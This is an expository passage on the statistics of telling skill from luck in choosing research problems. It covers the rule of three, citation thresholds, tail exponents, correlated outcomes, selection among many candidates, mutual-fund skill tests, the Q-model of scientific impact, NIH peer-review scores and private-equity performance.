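The *rule of three* gives the highest success rate that is still plausible after a record with no breakthroughs. A chooser with success rate p has no breakthrough in n choices with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of approximately 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients. After 90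 choices without a breakthrough, the limit is 3.3%, so the chooser could still be three times as good as the ordinary one. Ruling out a rate of 2% takes 150 choices without a breakthrough, and ruling out 1% takes 300.

The upper limit is a poor basis for decisions. According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, using upper 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire when they feed into later decisions, and it is better to combine the data with what is already known. A funder who ranked choosers by their upper limits would put someone with 40 failures (7.5%) above someone with 90 (3.3%), only because the first has a shorter record. Suppose instead that the funder knows choosers average about 1%, and counts this as 100 earlier choices with one breakthrough. The estimate is then 1 in 140, or 0.71%, after 40 failures and 1 in 190, or 0.53%, after 90. Both estimates are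 below average, and they differ little.

### Where to put the threshold

Lowering the threshold for a breakthrough gives more of them to count. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026), in *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, counted papers among the most cited 10% in their subject, using papers from 2022 to 2025 with a first or corresponding author in Ireland. About a quarter of all papers passed, because most journals belong to several subjects and a paper can qualify in any of them. Researchers with more than one such paper in a year tended to keep producing them in the following years, so the measure can detect a lasting difference between researchers within four years of data. That difference may not be skill at choosing problems, because every Irish co-author gets equal credit and a steady collaborator in a large, productive group would also score well.

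Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito (2022), in *Common bibliometric approaches fail to assess correctly the number of important scientific advances*, cite an estimate that landmark papers make up less than 0.02% of the world's output. At that rate, an institution of average efficiency that publishes 1,000 papers a year produces one landmark paper every five years. They estimate that a robust assessment would take about 50 years of counting.

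Their solution is to count common successes and extrapolate to rare ones. If citations follow a lognormal distribution, the share of an institution's papers that reach the world's top x% is roughly

(share in the top 10%)^(2 − log₁₀ x)

An institution with 20% of its papers in the top 10%, twice the world rate, should have 4% in the top 1% and 0.16% in the top 0.01%, which is 16 times the world rate. The advantage grows as the threshold gets stricter, which partly makes up for having fewer papers to count. The last column below gives the number of papers each side would need for a direct comparison with an average institution.

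| Threshold | Average institution | Better institution | Papers per institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10% | 20% | 200 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 4% | 420 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,400 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 5,900 |

If the formula holds, comparing results at the lowest threshold is the quickest way to find out who is better at the top. Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito's comparison of Stanford with the University of São Paulo depends on the formula. The two universities published almost the same number of papers in physical sciences and engineering over four years (3,708 and 3,681), but differ 47-fold in the top 0.01%. With so few papers, the 47-fold figure must be an extrapolation, and by the formula it corresponds to only a 2.6-fold difference in the top 10%.

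The formula fails for institutions that pursue several aims at once. In an example from Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito, one group publishes 500 papers with 20% in the top 10%, and another publishes 500 papers on incremental improvements with none in the top 10%. The first group alone should produce 0.8 papers in the top 0.01%. If an analyst merges the groups first, the share in the top 10% falls to 10% and the formula predicts only 0.1 papers in the top 0.01%, an eighth as many. Writing in 2023, they think something like this explains how Japan had won 17 Nobel Prizes since 2000 with less than 1% of its papers in the world's top 1%. Judging by a low threshold would also underrate a chooser who mixes many safe problems with a few bold ones.

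The choice of threshold can also reverse a ranking. *Improving disruptive research in the EU* (Rodríguez-Navarro, 2026) compared graphene papers written entirely within the EU with those written entirely within the US. The EU had more papers overall, 9,049 against 5,802, and more papers with up to 30 citations. But it had only 27 in the world's top 1%, against 125 for the US. Between 502 and 794 citations, the EU had one paper and the US nine. Ten papers are enough for a test here because the US rate per paper was 14 times the EU's. If the rates were equal, the US would have at least nine of the ten about once in 700 times. That calculation would be more convincing if the citation band had been fixed beforehand, but the US also led in the top 1%.

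A sensible threshold is therefore the lowest one that only the kinds of results the funder cares about would pass. The data can't determine which results those are. If nobody can specify them, it helps to set two thresholds in advance and check whether the same chooser leads at both.

### Finding larger breakthroughs

Two choosers may have breakthroughs equally often while one tends to find larger ones. Suppose payoffs above the threshold follow a power law, with a tail exponent α of 1.5 for the first chooser and 1.3 for the second. The second chooser's average breakthrough is then 44% larger, and breakthroughs at least 100 times the threshold make up 2.5 times as large a share of that chooser's total.

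The usual way to estimate the exponent is *Hill's estimator*, which takes the logarithm of each breakthrough's payoff divided by the threshold and averages these logarithms. The result estimates 1/α. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give its variance for large samples, which implies a standard error of (1/α)/√k for k breakthroughs. Putting this into the usual sample-size formula gives

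breakthroughs per chooser = 7.85 × (1/1.5² + 1/1.3²) / (1/1.3 − 1/1.5)² ≈ 770

If 1% of choices lead to breakthroughs, each chooser needs 77,000 choices to reach 770 breakthroughs, or more than 850 careers of 90 choices. Counting how many breakthroughs exceed ten times the threshold is simpler, but it requires about 1,800 breakthroughs per chooser because it ignores how large the other breakthroughs are.

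Even 770 is optimistic, because the calculation assumes an exact power law from the threshold upwards. Belzile and Davison, who review more than 40 methods of choosing a threshold, explain that a high threshold leaves few observations, while a low one lets in data that do not belong to the tail. *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes under General Conditions* (2026) reports simulations in which each sample had 10,000 observations from a distribution that approaches a power law only far out. A test using the largest 500 observations from each sample distinguished exponents of 2 and 3 about 89% of the time, but exponents of 3 and 4 only about half the time. With exact power laws and Hill's estimator, 500 tail observations per sample would distinguish 3 from 4 more than 99% of the time.

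Even the general shape of a distribution's tail is hard to establish. *Testing for tail behavior using extreme spacings* (2010) cites a finding by Heyde and Kou that telling a power-law tail from an exponential one can take tens or hundreds of thousands of observations. A chooser with two or three huge successes may well be gifted at finding the largest breakthroughs, but no record of realistic length could separate that gift from luck using only the sizes of the successes.

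## Linked outcomes and the best record among many choosers

The sample sizes so far assume that a chooser's projects succeed or fail independently, and that the tester picked the choosers before seeing their records. Neither assumption usually holds. A researcher's projects often depend on the same method or idea, and people tend to ask whether someone is good at choosing problems only after a striking success.

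### Choices that succeed or fail together

If a new instrument works, every project that relies on it benefits, and if it fails, they all suffer. Suppose that n outcomes each have standard deviation σ, and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

instead of σ²/n, so the record carries only as much information as a smaller number of independent choices:

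effective number of choices = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between outcomes, 100 choices count as about 9 independent ones, and 1,000 count as 9.9. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which here is 10. Even at that limit, two choosers must differ by 1.25 standard deviations for a test to have 80% power.

Only shared luck counts towards ρ, because although skill also makes successes cluster in one chooser's record, that clustering is what a tester is trying to detect.

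With a base rate of 1%, a correlation of 0.1 means that if one choice becomes a breakthrough, the chance for any other choice in the record rises from 1% to 10.9%. Much weaker correlations also limit statistical power. Detecting a doubled breakthrough rate with 80% power takes about 2,300 independent choices per chooser, and the effective number of independent choices can reach 2,300 only if the correlation, ρ, is below 0.00043. A correlation of 0.00043 means that one breakthrough raises the chance for another choice from 1% to 1.04%. If the correlation within each record is any stronger, the test cannot reach 80% power, however many choices each record contains.

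Suppose a researcher makes twenty bets on one paradigm, meaning a shared set of methods and assumptions, that has a 10% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each bet has a 10% chance of becoming a breakthrough. If it isn't, every bet fails. Each bet then has the usual 1% chance overall, but the correlation between bets, ρ, is 0.09, so the twenty count as about seven independent bets. Compared with twenty independent bets, the chance of at least one breakthrough falls from 18% to 9%, while the chance of three or more rises from 0.1% to 3.2%. A tester who assumed independence would see three breakthroughs as a one-in-a-thousand event and infer skill, even though an ordinary researcher making these bets has about a one-in-thirty chance of getting them.

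An AI model can make many choices quickly because thousands of copies can work at once. The copies are all the same chooser, so a tester can pool their records without working out which ones belong together, as they would have to with human careers. But the copies share their training, so if the model overrates some method, they will all tend to favor it. Copies that pick the same problem add no evidence. If 1,000 copies make ten choices each, and the outcomes have a correlation of 0.01, the 10,000 choices count as about 99 independent ones.

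Spreading choices over unrelated fields recovers most of the loss. If ρ is 0.1 within each field and zero between fields, 100 choices spread evenly over 20 fields count as 71 independent choices, compared with 9 if all 100 are in one field. Comparing choosers who depend on the same luck also helps. If two choosers both bet on the same paradigm, its success or failure affects both records, and much of that effect cancels out when the records are compared. But that comparison can't show which chooser is better at choosing paradigms.

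### Hot streaks

Success also clusters in time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied 20,040 scientists, 3,480 artists and 6,233 film directors in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*. They scored each scientific paper by the logarithm of its citations after ten years. A scientist's best and second-best papers could each come at any point in the sequence of papers, but the two tended to be close together. They were consecutive 1.57 times as often as when the researchers shuffled the order of papers within each career.

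A simple model reproduces this pattern. Each paper's score comes from a bell curve whose average is fixed except during a randomly timed streak, when it is higher. When Liu and colleagues fitted the model to real careers, 90% of scientists had at least one streak, and about two thirds of those had only one. Streaks typically lasted about 3.7 years, and scientists did not publish more papers during them.

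The shuffling test is better evidence than the 90% figure, which depends on the model's assumption that performance jumps between fixed levels. The effect is also modest. In a career of 50 papers, the best two would be neighbours 4% of the time by chance, and 1.57 times that is about 6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that an innovator may stumble on a groundbreaking idea and get several works out of it. Counting each of those papers as a separate good choice would overstate the evidence. Whatever the cause, a five-year record depends partly on whether it includes a streak, so two equally good scientists can look very different over the same five years.

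### The best record among many

Suppose 1,000 choosers each make 50 independent choices. Of these choosers, 990 are ordinary and have a 1% chance of a breakthrough with each choice, while 10 are skilled and have a 5% chance. A skilled chooser is 33 times as likely as an ordinary one to make at least three breakthroughs (46% against 1.4%). But there are so many more ordinary choosers that about 14 of them do so, compared with about 5 of the skilled ones. Only about a quarter of the choosers with at least three breakthroughs are therefore skilled.

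| Breakthroughs in 50 choices | Ordinary choosers who reach this | Skilled choosers who reach this | Skilled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 13.7 | 4.6 | 25% |
| 4 or more | 1.6 | 2.4 | 60% |
| 5 or more | 0.14 | 1.0 | 88% |

Requiring more breakthroughs makes a star record more trustworthy, but requiring five misses nine of the ten skilled choosers. Collecting a second record works better. If everyone with at least three breakthroughs makes 50 new choices, about 2.1 skilled choosers and 0.2 ordinary ones will reach three again, so 92% of the repeat stars are skilled. This takes another full round of choices and follow-up, and the tester has to leave out the breakthroughs that first drew attention to the chooser.

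When outcomes are linked, requiring more breakthroughs can fail to identify skilled choosers any better. Suppose that every chooser puts all 50 bets on one paradigm, and that ordinary choosers pick a sound paradigm 10% of the time and skilled choosers 50% of the time. As before, each bet on a sound paradigm has a 10% chance. The average breakthrough rate per bet is still 1% for ordinary choosers and 5% for skilled ones, but about 88 ordinary choosers and 4 skilled ones now reach three breakthroughs. Only 5% of those who reach three are skilled, and the share is the same among those who reach five. The first breakthrough already shows that the paradigm is sound, so further ones add no evidence of skill.

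Testers can allow for the number of choosers by requiring stronger evidence from each. The simplest method, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% significance level by the number of choosers. For 1,000 choosers, this raises the threshold from 1.96 to 4.06 standard errors. With thin-tailed payoffs, the higher threshold roughly triples the number of choices needed for 80% power.

Harvey and Liu (2020), in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, estimated such bars directly from the past returns of investment strategies. If no strategy works, the bar for a 5% false alarm rate is 3.2 standard errors in a collection of hundreds of strategies and 4.9 in a collection of about 18,000. An earlier analysis of the larger collection implied that at least 1,800 strategies were truly profitable. Harvey and Liu found about 18 after applying a correction that limits false discoveries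 to 10% of discoveries.

### Luck with a heavy tail

When records follow a bell curve, the best record produced by luck alone improves slowly as more choosers join. The best of 10 is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. When payoffs follow a power law with tail exponent α, the largest payoff among N equally good choosers grows as N^(1/α). Going from 10 choosers to 1,000 multiplies it by 4.6 at α = 3, by 22 at α = 1.5 and by 720 at α = 0.7.

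A modest advantage in skill is hard to detect from the best record among many choosers. A chooser whose payoffs are all twice as large is 2^α times as likely as an ordinary chooser to have the largest payoff, or 2.8 times at α = 1.5. If 10 of 1,000 choosers have this advantage, the winner is one of them 2.8% of the time, compared with 1% for a chooser drawn at random. As long as the power law holds, a larger winning payoff doesn't make the winner more likely to be one of the 10.

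Extreme records are even less informative when skill adds to heavy-tailed luck instead of multiplying it. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated firms whose performance was the sum of skill and luck. Skill was 0 or 1 with equal probability, and luck came from either a bell curve or a distribution with a tail exponent of 1. With the heavy-tailed luck, a firm that performs at 1.6 has a 72% chance of being skilled. The chance falls to 55% at 10 and 50.5% at 100, because luck of 100 is almost as common as luck of 99. With bell-curve luck, a firm that performs at 3 has a 92% chance of being skilled.

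In each round of the simulation, the worst tenth of 50 firms dropped out and new firms replaced them. When firms kept the same heavy-tailed luck for life, the share of skilled firms first rose and then fell back towards one half. Firms that had survived 100 rounds were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. When each firm drew new luck in every round, the skilled share rose steadily, even with the heavy tail, because each round was a separate test.

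A long career is much better evidence of skill at choosing problems if the luck in one project doesn't carry over to the next. A researcher whose money, students and reputation all come from one early success may have passed only one independent test of that skill in thirty years.

### When the most successful are not the ablest

Success can also make further success more likely. In a model that Denrell and Liu published in 2012, five million simulated players each played 50 rounds, and a success in one round raised the chance of success in the next. The players differed in skill and in how strongly each round affected the next. According to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now, skill peaked among players with about 40 successes and declined after that, so the players with 50 successes were not the most skilled.

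Suppose, as an extreme case, that two players play a game of 50 rounds. One has a 50% chance of success in the first round and then repeats that result in every later round. The other has an 80% chance in each round, independently. The first player gets a perfect score half the time, and the second about once in 70,000 games, so a perfect score almost certainly belongs to the less skilled player. But the first player can only score 0 or 50, so a score of 40 must come from the second player, whose average is 40.

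The pop charts show a similar pattern. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) cites an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 averaged no better than 40th to 45th place with their next single, while acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted next result. Ordinary regression to the mean would shrink the top acts' lead but not reverse the order. However, the next chart position also measures popularity, so this is only indirect evidence about talent.

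Denrell and Liu explain in *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip* that the model also requires the strength of the feedback to differ between settings and be unknown to the observer, so that an extreme result suggests strong feedback. If everyone already knows that feedback is strong in an industry, the argument doesn't apply. In research, the argument is most plausible for payoffs such as citations, which attract more citations, and less so for payoffs such as lives saved. Liu and Tsay's exploratory survey of academics found that, among moderately highly cited papers, more citations could go with fewer votes for impact, particularly in management research.

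People find it hard to allow for this. According to a University of Warwick press release on the 2012 work, 58% of observers in an experiment still took the most successful performers for the most skilled, even though they had clear feedback and were rewarded for accuracy.

Taking bigger risks also helps a chooser finish first in a large crowd. Liu and Tsay trace this to a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which the winner among very many competitors is likely to be the one whose performance varies most, whatever its average. Suppose cautious choosers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and bold ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. With two of each, the best cautious chooser typically scores 1.6 and the best bold one 1.1. With 500 of each, the scores are 4.0 and 6.1. Bold choosers can also have the higher average, but finishing first among 1,000 is not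 evidence of that.

Even a little luck can decide who comes first if the leading candidates are nearly equal in skill. In a simulation from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, luck played a 5% role in results, but only half of the top 1% of performers were also in the top 1% for skill. For the top 0.1%, the share was one in ten. A direct calculation also gives about half for the top 1% if skill and luck are both spread evenly between fixed limits. The figure would be much higher if skill followed a bell curve, because the best would then differ more in skill. People who pass the same series of selection hurdles can end up similar, as March argued in 1977. A committee comparing eminent professors may therefore be choosing among people of nearly equal skill.

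### The dispute over mutual funds

Mutual funds are an easier case than research, because their returns arrive every month and there are thousands of funds to study. Even so, financial economists have long disagreed about whether any fund managers have skill. The usual measure is a fund's *excess return*, the part of its return that its exposure to broad market factors doesn't explain. (Finance calls this "alpha", which has nothing to do with the tail exponent.)

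Kosowski and colleagues in 2006 and Fama and French in 2010 used similar data and the same basic method. They subtracted each fund's estimated excess return from its record, so that every fund had an excess return of zero. They then resampled the adjusted records many times to see how good the best funds would look through luck alone. Kosowski and colleagues concluded that a substantial fraction of real funds did better than luck alone would explain, while Fama and French concluded that few or none did.

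Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on simulated data in which they knew which funds had skill. Kosowski and colleagues' method had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, but its actual rate was 8.5% to 23.2%, depending on which part of the ranking the test used. Harvey and Liu attribute the excess to the method's resampling, which separates the funds' luck from the market movements of the same months.

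Fama and French's method resamples whole months, but it includes funds with as few as eight months of data. When resampling leaves such a fund with even fewer months, its results can look exceptionally good by chance, which sets the benchmark for luck too high. In a simulation of 186 funds over five years, Harvey and Liu gave 5% of the funds an excess return equal to 0.75 times its random variation. At a 10% significance level, Fama and French's method had at most 15% power to detect that any funds were skilled. Using only funds with complete records raised the power to 22.4%. Even when 10% of the funds were skilled and their excess return equaled its random variation, the power reached only 66.3%.

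In these complete records, the best skilled fund averaged 2.94 standard errors above zero, and the best unskilled fund averaged 2.65. If 0.75 is an annual ratio, detecting one such fund takes about 14 years of data at the usual 5% level and 80% power. If the fund is one of 1,000 candidates, the Bonferroni correction raises this to about 43 years.

Researchers also dispute how many funds have skill. In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) estimated that 75% of funds had an excess return of zero after expenses, and that almost no skilled funds remained by 2006. Such methods assume that a fund with a true excess return of zero is equally likely to have any p-value between 0 and 1, while funds with real skill, or a real lack of it, should have p-values near 0. Doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the number of zero-return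 funds.

That estimate is too high when the individual tests have little power. A fund whose true excess return is one standard error from zero still has a p-value above 0.5 about 33% of the time, so the method counts 65% of such funds as having no excess return. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) also found, in simulations based on fund data, that the method misclassified 65% of funds whose true excess return was plus or minus 2% a year. Adding observations per fund reduced the error, but adding funds did not.

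They also found an inconsistency in the estimates for real funds. Expenses average about 1% a year, so if 75% of funds have an excess return of exactly zero after expenses, at least 75% should have a positive excess return before expenses, but the same method finds only 10%. A reply, *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance* (2020), argues that reasonable changes to the simulation's assumptions make the bias considerably smaller, and that the method performs much better with data up to 2018. Both sides find that longer records reduce the bias.

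When power is this low, failing to find skill is very weak evidence that there is none. A test with a 10% false alarm rate and 22.4% power gives a negative result 90% of the time if no fund has skill, and 78% of the time if one fund in twenty does. A negative result therefore favours "no skill" by less than 1.2 to 1. If a researcher with 90 choices fails the earlier test against a known base rate, the result favours "ordinary" over "twice as good" by about 1.1 to 1.

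## How much choosers differ in real records

The sample sizes so far are based on assumed differences between choosers, such as a doubled breakthrough rate, but real choosers may differ by more or less. Scientists' publication records are the largest body of evidence on this, but they measure success by citations, which depend on much besides the choice of problem.

### A personal factor in citations

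Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, proposed the *Q-model*:

citations of a paper after ten years = Q × p

Q is a property of the scientist and stays the same for a whole career. The other factor, p, is luck, and it varies from paper to paper according to a distribution that all scientists share. Both are lognormal, so the logarithm of a paper's citations is the sum of two normally distributed variables. To estimate Q, an analyst averages the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtracts the average of log p, and exponentiates the result. A single enormous hit therefore changes the estimate very little.

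Sinatra and colleagues fitted the Q-model to 2,887 physicists whose publication records spanned at least 20 years. They compared it with a simpler model in which every paper comes from the same distribution, so prolific scientists have better best papers only because they get more draws. The simpler model did not match the real best papers, but the Q-model reproduced how they vary with a scientist's output (R² = 0.97) and with the citations of the scientist's other papers (R² = 0.99). Ranking physicists by Q also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, number of papers or most cited paper.

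In the fitted model, log p has a variance of 0.93 and log Q a variance of 0.21, so luck accounts for 82% of the variance in log citations. A physicist whose log Q is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.6 times as many citations per paper as an average one.

Sinatra and colleagues report that the error in Q falls below 10% after 20 papers, but their own variances imply a larger error. The standard error of log Q after 20 papers is √(0.93/20) = 0.22, or roughly 22%, and reducing it to 10% takes 93 papers. Forecasts from early papers were also less reliable than the model implies. They used each scientist's first 20 papers to predict the h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) after 40 papers. The actual value fell within two standard deviations of the forecast for 71% of scientists, compared with about 95% expected from well-calibrated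 forecasts.

Q seems fairly stable over a career. For 95% of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, the estimates from the first and second halves of their careers differed by no more than chance would explain. But with 25 papers in each half, chance alone can separate the two estimates by a factor of 1.7, so a moderate change in one person would often go unnoticed. Liu and colleagues, who found the hot streaks, conclude that a constant Q describes differences between scientists well but misses what happens within a career.

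*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the model to 28 kinds of career in science, film, music and books. Across the scientific fields, luck's share of the variance in log impact ranged from 51.7% in theoretical computer science to 55.5% in space science. The paper's estimates for physics give 54%, far below the 82% in the earlier work.

Either share can be turned into a sample size. Suppose we want to tell a scientist whose log Q is one standard deviation above average from an average one. With a luck share of 54%, the formula for comparing logarithms gives

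papers per scientist = 2 × 7.85 × 0.54 / 0.46 ≈ 18

Telling the two scientists apart takes far longer if you count only papers in the field's top 1%. In the same model, the better scientist gets 1.2% of their papers into the top 1%, and the average scientist only 0.08%, because people with a high Q write most of the top papers.

| Luck share | Papers per scientist, log citations | Top-1% rate, average and better scientist | Papers per scientist, counting top-1% papers |
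|---|---|---|---|
| 54% (Janosov and colleagues) | 18 | 0.08% and 1.2% | 540 |
| 82% (Sinatra and colleagues) | 70 | 0.5% and 1.8% | 980 |

The 540 comes from the normal approximation, but only about seven top papers would decide the comparison, and an exact test needs about 770 papers per scientist. These numbers are still well below the 2,300 choices needed for a doubled breakthrough rate, because the better scientist here has 16 times the average rate in the first row and 3.6 times in the second. If Q measured skill at choosing problems, and citations measured value, real choosers would differ by much more than the earlier examples assumed.

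### Doubts about the personal factor

The luck shares are suspiciously alike, lying between about 51% and 56% for all 28 kinds of career. Janosov and colleagues measured hip-hop artists' impact by plays on a music website and astronomers' impact by citations, yet the two groups' luck shares are within five percentage points of each other. It would be surprising if such different careers had almost the same mixture of luck and ability, so the fitting procedure may have produced some of the agreement. A supplementary table also has estimates for psychology, which is not among the 28, and these imply a luck share of 73%.

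The disagreement between the two physics estimates is another reason for caution. The 2016 sample contained only physicists with long careers, who had survived many rounds of selection and so may differ less in Q than physicists in general. That could explain why the later estimate of the variance of log Q is higher (0.38 against 0.21), but not why the later estimate of luck's variance is only half as large. The 54% and 82% are best read as two rough estimates of the same quantity, and the sample sizes they imply for log citations differ by a factor of almost four.

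Lasting differences between scientists can also arise when their abilities are equal. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) simulated 1,000 identical scientists with 25 papers each. The first citations went to papers at random. After that, authors mostly copied citations from earlier reference lists, and the chance of copying a citation rose in proportion to the logarithm of the cited scientist's total citations. One citation in ten was a self-citation. In more than half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers, which would happen only 0.2% of the time if citations landed without regard to the author. Log Q and log p in the simulated careers also followed bell curves that resembled the real ones.

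Simkin adds that Sinatra and colleagues incorrectly drew the simpler model's curve in one of their two tests of that model. The corrected curve lies much closer to the Q-model's, although the Q-model still fits better.

The simulation matches the real data only qualitatively, so it shows that reputation could produce such a pattern but doesn't establish that it did. In Simkin's evidence on prizes, only 6 of 22 winners of the Abel Prize in mathematics are on a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists. But that is 27% of the winners, compared with 0.93% of all mathematicians, so citations do carry information about achievement.

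*Top performers and top journals* (2026) reports a much smaller personal factor. It models which of 144,314 authors became top performers in a given period. After allowing for period and discipline, it attributes less than 1% of the remaining variance to permanent differences between authors. An author one standard deviation above average has only about 19% higher odds of being a top performer. But the data have fewer than two observations per author, so they contain little information about who is consistently good. The definition of a top performer also depends on discipline and period, which alone explain nearly all of the variation in the model.

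### Choice and execution

Even if Q is real and lasting, it may not be skill at choosing problems. A scientist's record also depends on their ability to carry out the work, their funding and colleagues, their field's citation habits, and their reputation.

The Q-model cannot separate skill at choosing projects from skill at executing them. Sinatra and colleagues describe a scientist as picking a project of random potential p and then improving on it by the factor Q, so they attribute Q entirely to execution and treat the choice of project as luck. But suppose one physicist executes projects 1.6 times as well as average, and another regularly picks projects with 1.6 times the average potential. Both get 1.6 times as many citations per paper, so both have the same Q. More papers would not help distinguish them, because a constant advantage in execution doesn't average out as luck does.

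Field matters just as much. If papers in one subfield typically collect twice as many citations as papers elsewhere, their log citation counts are higher by ln 2 = 0.69. The two estimates of the standard deviation of log Q in physics are 0.46 and 0.62, so an average scientist in that subfield would look more than one standard deviation better than an average scientist elsewhere. Sinatra and colleagues checked that the pattern persists within a single area of physics and when they divide the credit for a paper among its authors. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how far Q depends on education, institution or the size of the research community, and that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected those things instead of ability.

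Resources and reputation can turn one lucky result into a lasting advantage. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) cites evidence that scientists who narrowly won an early grant later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly missed it. The two groups had nearly the same scores, so skill can hardly explain so large a gap. The paper also cites experiments with artificial music markets, in which social influence weakened the link between a song's quality and its success. Most of these influences would make Q overstate how much scientists differ in their choice of problems.

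### Grant reviewers

Funders choose projects without carrying them out, so their decisions are closer to a pure test of how well they choose. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each application a percentile score, where lower is better, and generally funds applications in order of score until the money runs out.

An analysis of 137,215 NIH research grants from 1980 to 2008 found that reviewers' scores do predict results. Among grants from the same review group and year, a score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that cited the research, after adjusting for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. The scores predicted the best results most strongly. The same difference in score was associated with 19% fewer papers in the top 1% by citations and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%.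 The scores did not help screen out poorly cited papers, so in the first section's terms, these reviewers were better at finding breakthroughs than at avoiding failures.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 of these grants with scores of 20 or better, the range in which funding decisions now fall. The scores explained about 1% of the variance in productivity. If we draw one grant with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, the first has the better score only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

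Fang and colleagues also say that if reviewers could fund only half of these grants, a grant in the more cited half would have a 58% chance of being chosen. That seems too high. They report average scores of 9.2 for the more cited half and 9.9 for the less cited half, with a standard deviation of about 5.6, which implies about 53%.

The two analyses mostly describe the same data in different ways, though they sound contradictory. In the reanalysis, each extra point went with 9.6 fewer citations. The better-scored and worse-scored halves of the grants differed by roughly ten points, so funding the better half instead of the worse would bring in almost 100 more citations per grant, compared with an average of 291 across all 137,215 grants. Citations vary so much from grant to grant that even this gap explains only 1% of the variance. Part of the gap is not due to the reviewers, because Fang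 and colleagues could not adjust for the year of award, and later grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. The adjusted 15% is therefore the safer estimate of what the reviewers' judgement added.

Detecting a correlation this weak with 80% power takes about 1,000 grants. Fang and colleagues cite two earlier studies at single NIH institutes that found no correlation between scores and productivity. One covered just over 400 grants and had about a 42% chance of detecting a correlation of this size, so its negative result is weak evidence that there was none. The other covered 1,492 grants and had about a 93% chance, so its negative result is good evidence that scores predicted less at that institute.

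All these studies have a serious problem because rejected projects have no outcomes. A sample of funded grants can't show whether reviewers are excellent at discarding hopeless applications, or whether they also reject brilliant ones. The few funded grants with very poor scores can't stand in for the rejected applications. About 1% of the 137,215 grants scored worse than 50, and among these, worse scores went with more citations, presumably because NIH staff had seen something in them that the reviewers missed. Following up the rejected applicants doesn't solve the problem either, because the grant itself affects how much research they can do. Funders can get around this by awarding some grants at random.

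The scores also reflect more than the choice of problem. NIH asks reviewers to judge the investigator's skill and the research environment as well as the application's significance, approach and innovation. Adjusting for the applicant's past record removes some of the influence of skill and environment, but not the influence of whatever else reviewers know about the applicant.

### How many reviewers a score needs

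A score can also predict poorly because the reviewers disagree. Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008), in *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, calculated how many reviewers an average score needs to lie within a margin L of the value that unlimited reviewers would give:

reviewers = (1.96 × σ / L)²

If the standard deviation of single reviewers' scores, σ, is 1 on the 1-to-5 scale that NIH then used, four reviewers give a margin of error of about one point. Reducing the margin to 0.1 requires 384 reviewers, and reducing it to 0.01 requires almost 40,000. Yet NIH averaged its scores to two decimal places, and some funding decisions depended on differences that small.

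The σ of 1 came from undergraduates who rated proposals for short films, so the exact numbers may not apply to scientists. The formula also covers only one proposal. Detecting a true difference of 0.1 between two proposals with 80% power would require about 1,570 reviewers for each.

More recent data also show wide disagreement among researchers. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) attributes 26% of the variance in ratings of published papers to differences in judges' overall severity, and only 18% to differences between papers. If each paper has its own set of four judges, slightly less than half of the variance in the average ratings reflects differences between papers. Raising that share to 80% takes about 18 judges per paper. The average would still measure only what judges agree on, and they can all rate a paper highly when its problem leads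 nowhere.

### Private-equity funds

Like research funders, private-equity investors have to judge choosers from a few slow results. A private-equity firm raises a series of funds, and each fund buys stakes in companies and runs for about ten years. Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, studied 1,924 completed funds from 831 firms. Among venture capital firms, which back young companies, the median firm had completed just one fund.

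Short records can show that firms differ without showing which ones are good. In an example from Korteweg and Sørensen, 60 firms make two investments each, and half of all the investments succeed. If the firms were equally good, about 15 would have two successes, 30 would have one and 15 would have none. A split of 20, 20 and 20 has more firms at the extremes, which suggests that some firms are better than others. With only 60 firms this could still be chance, but with many thousands it could not. We would expect that split if the firms' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A firm with two successes would then have a 70% chance of being among the best third.

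The same reasoning implies large differences in skill among the real funds. Firms in the top quarter for expected returns beat those in the bottom quarter by seven to eight percentage points a year, after fees. But in venture capital, these lasting differences between firms account for only 3.5% of the variance in funds' total log returns.

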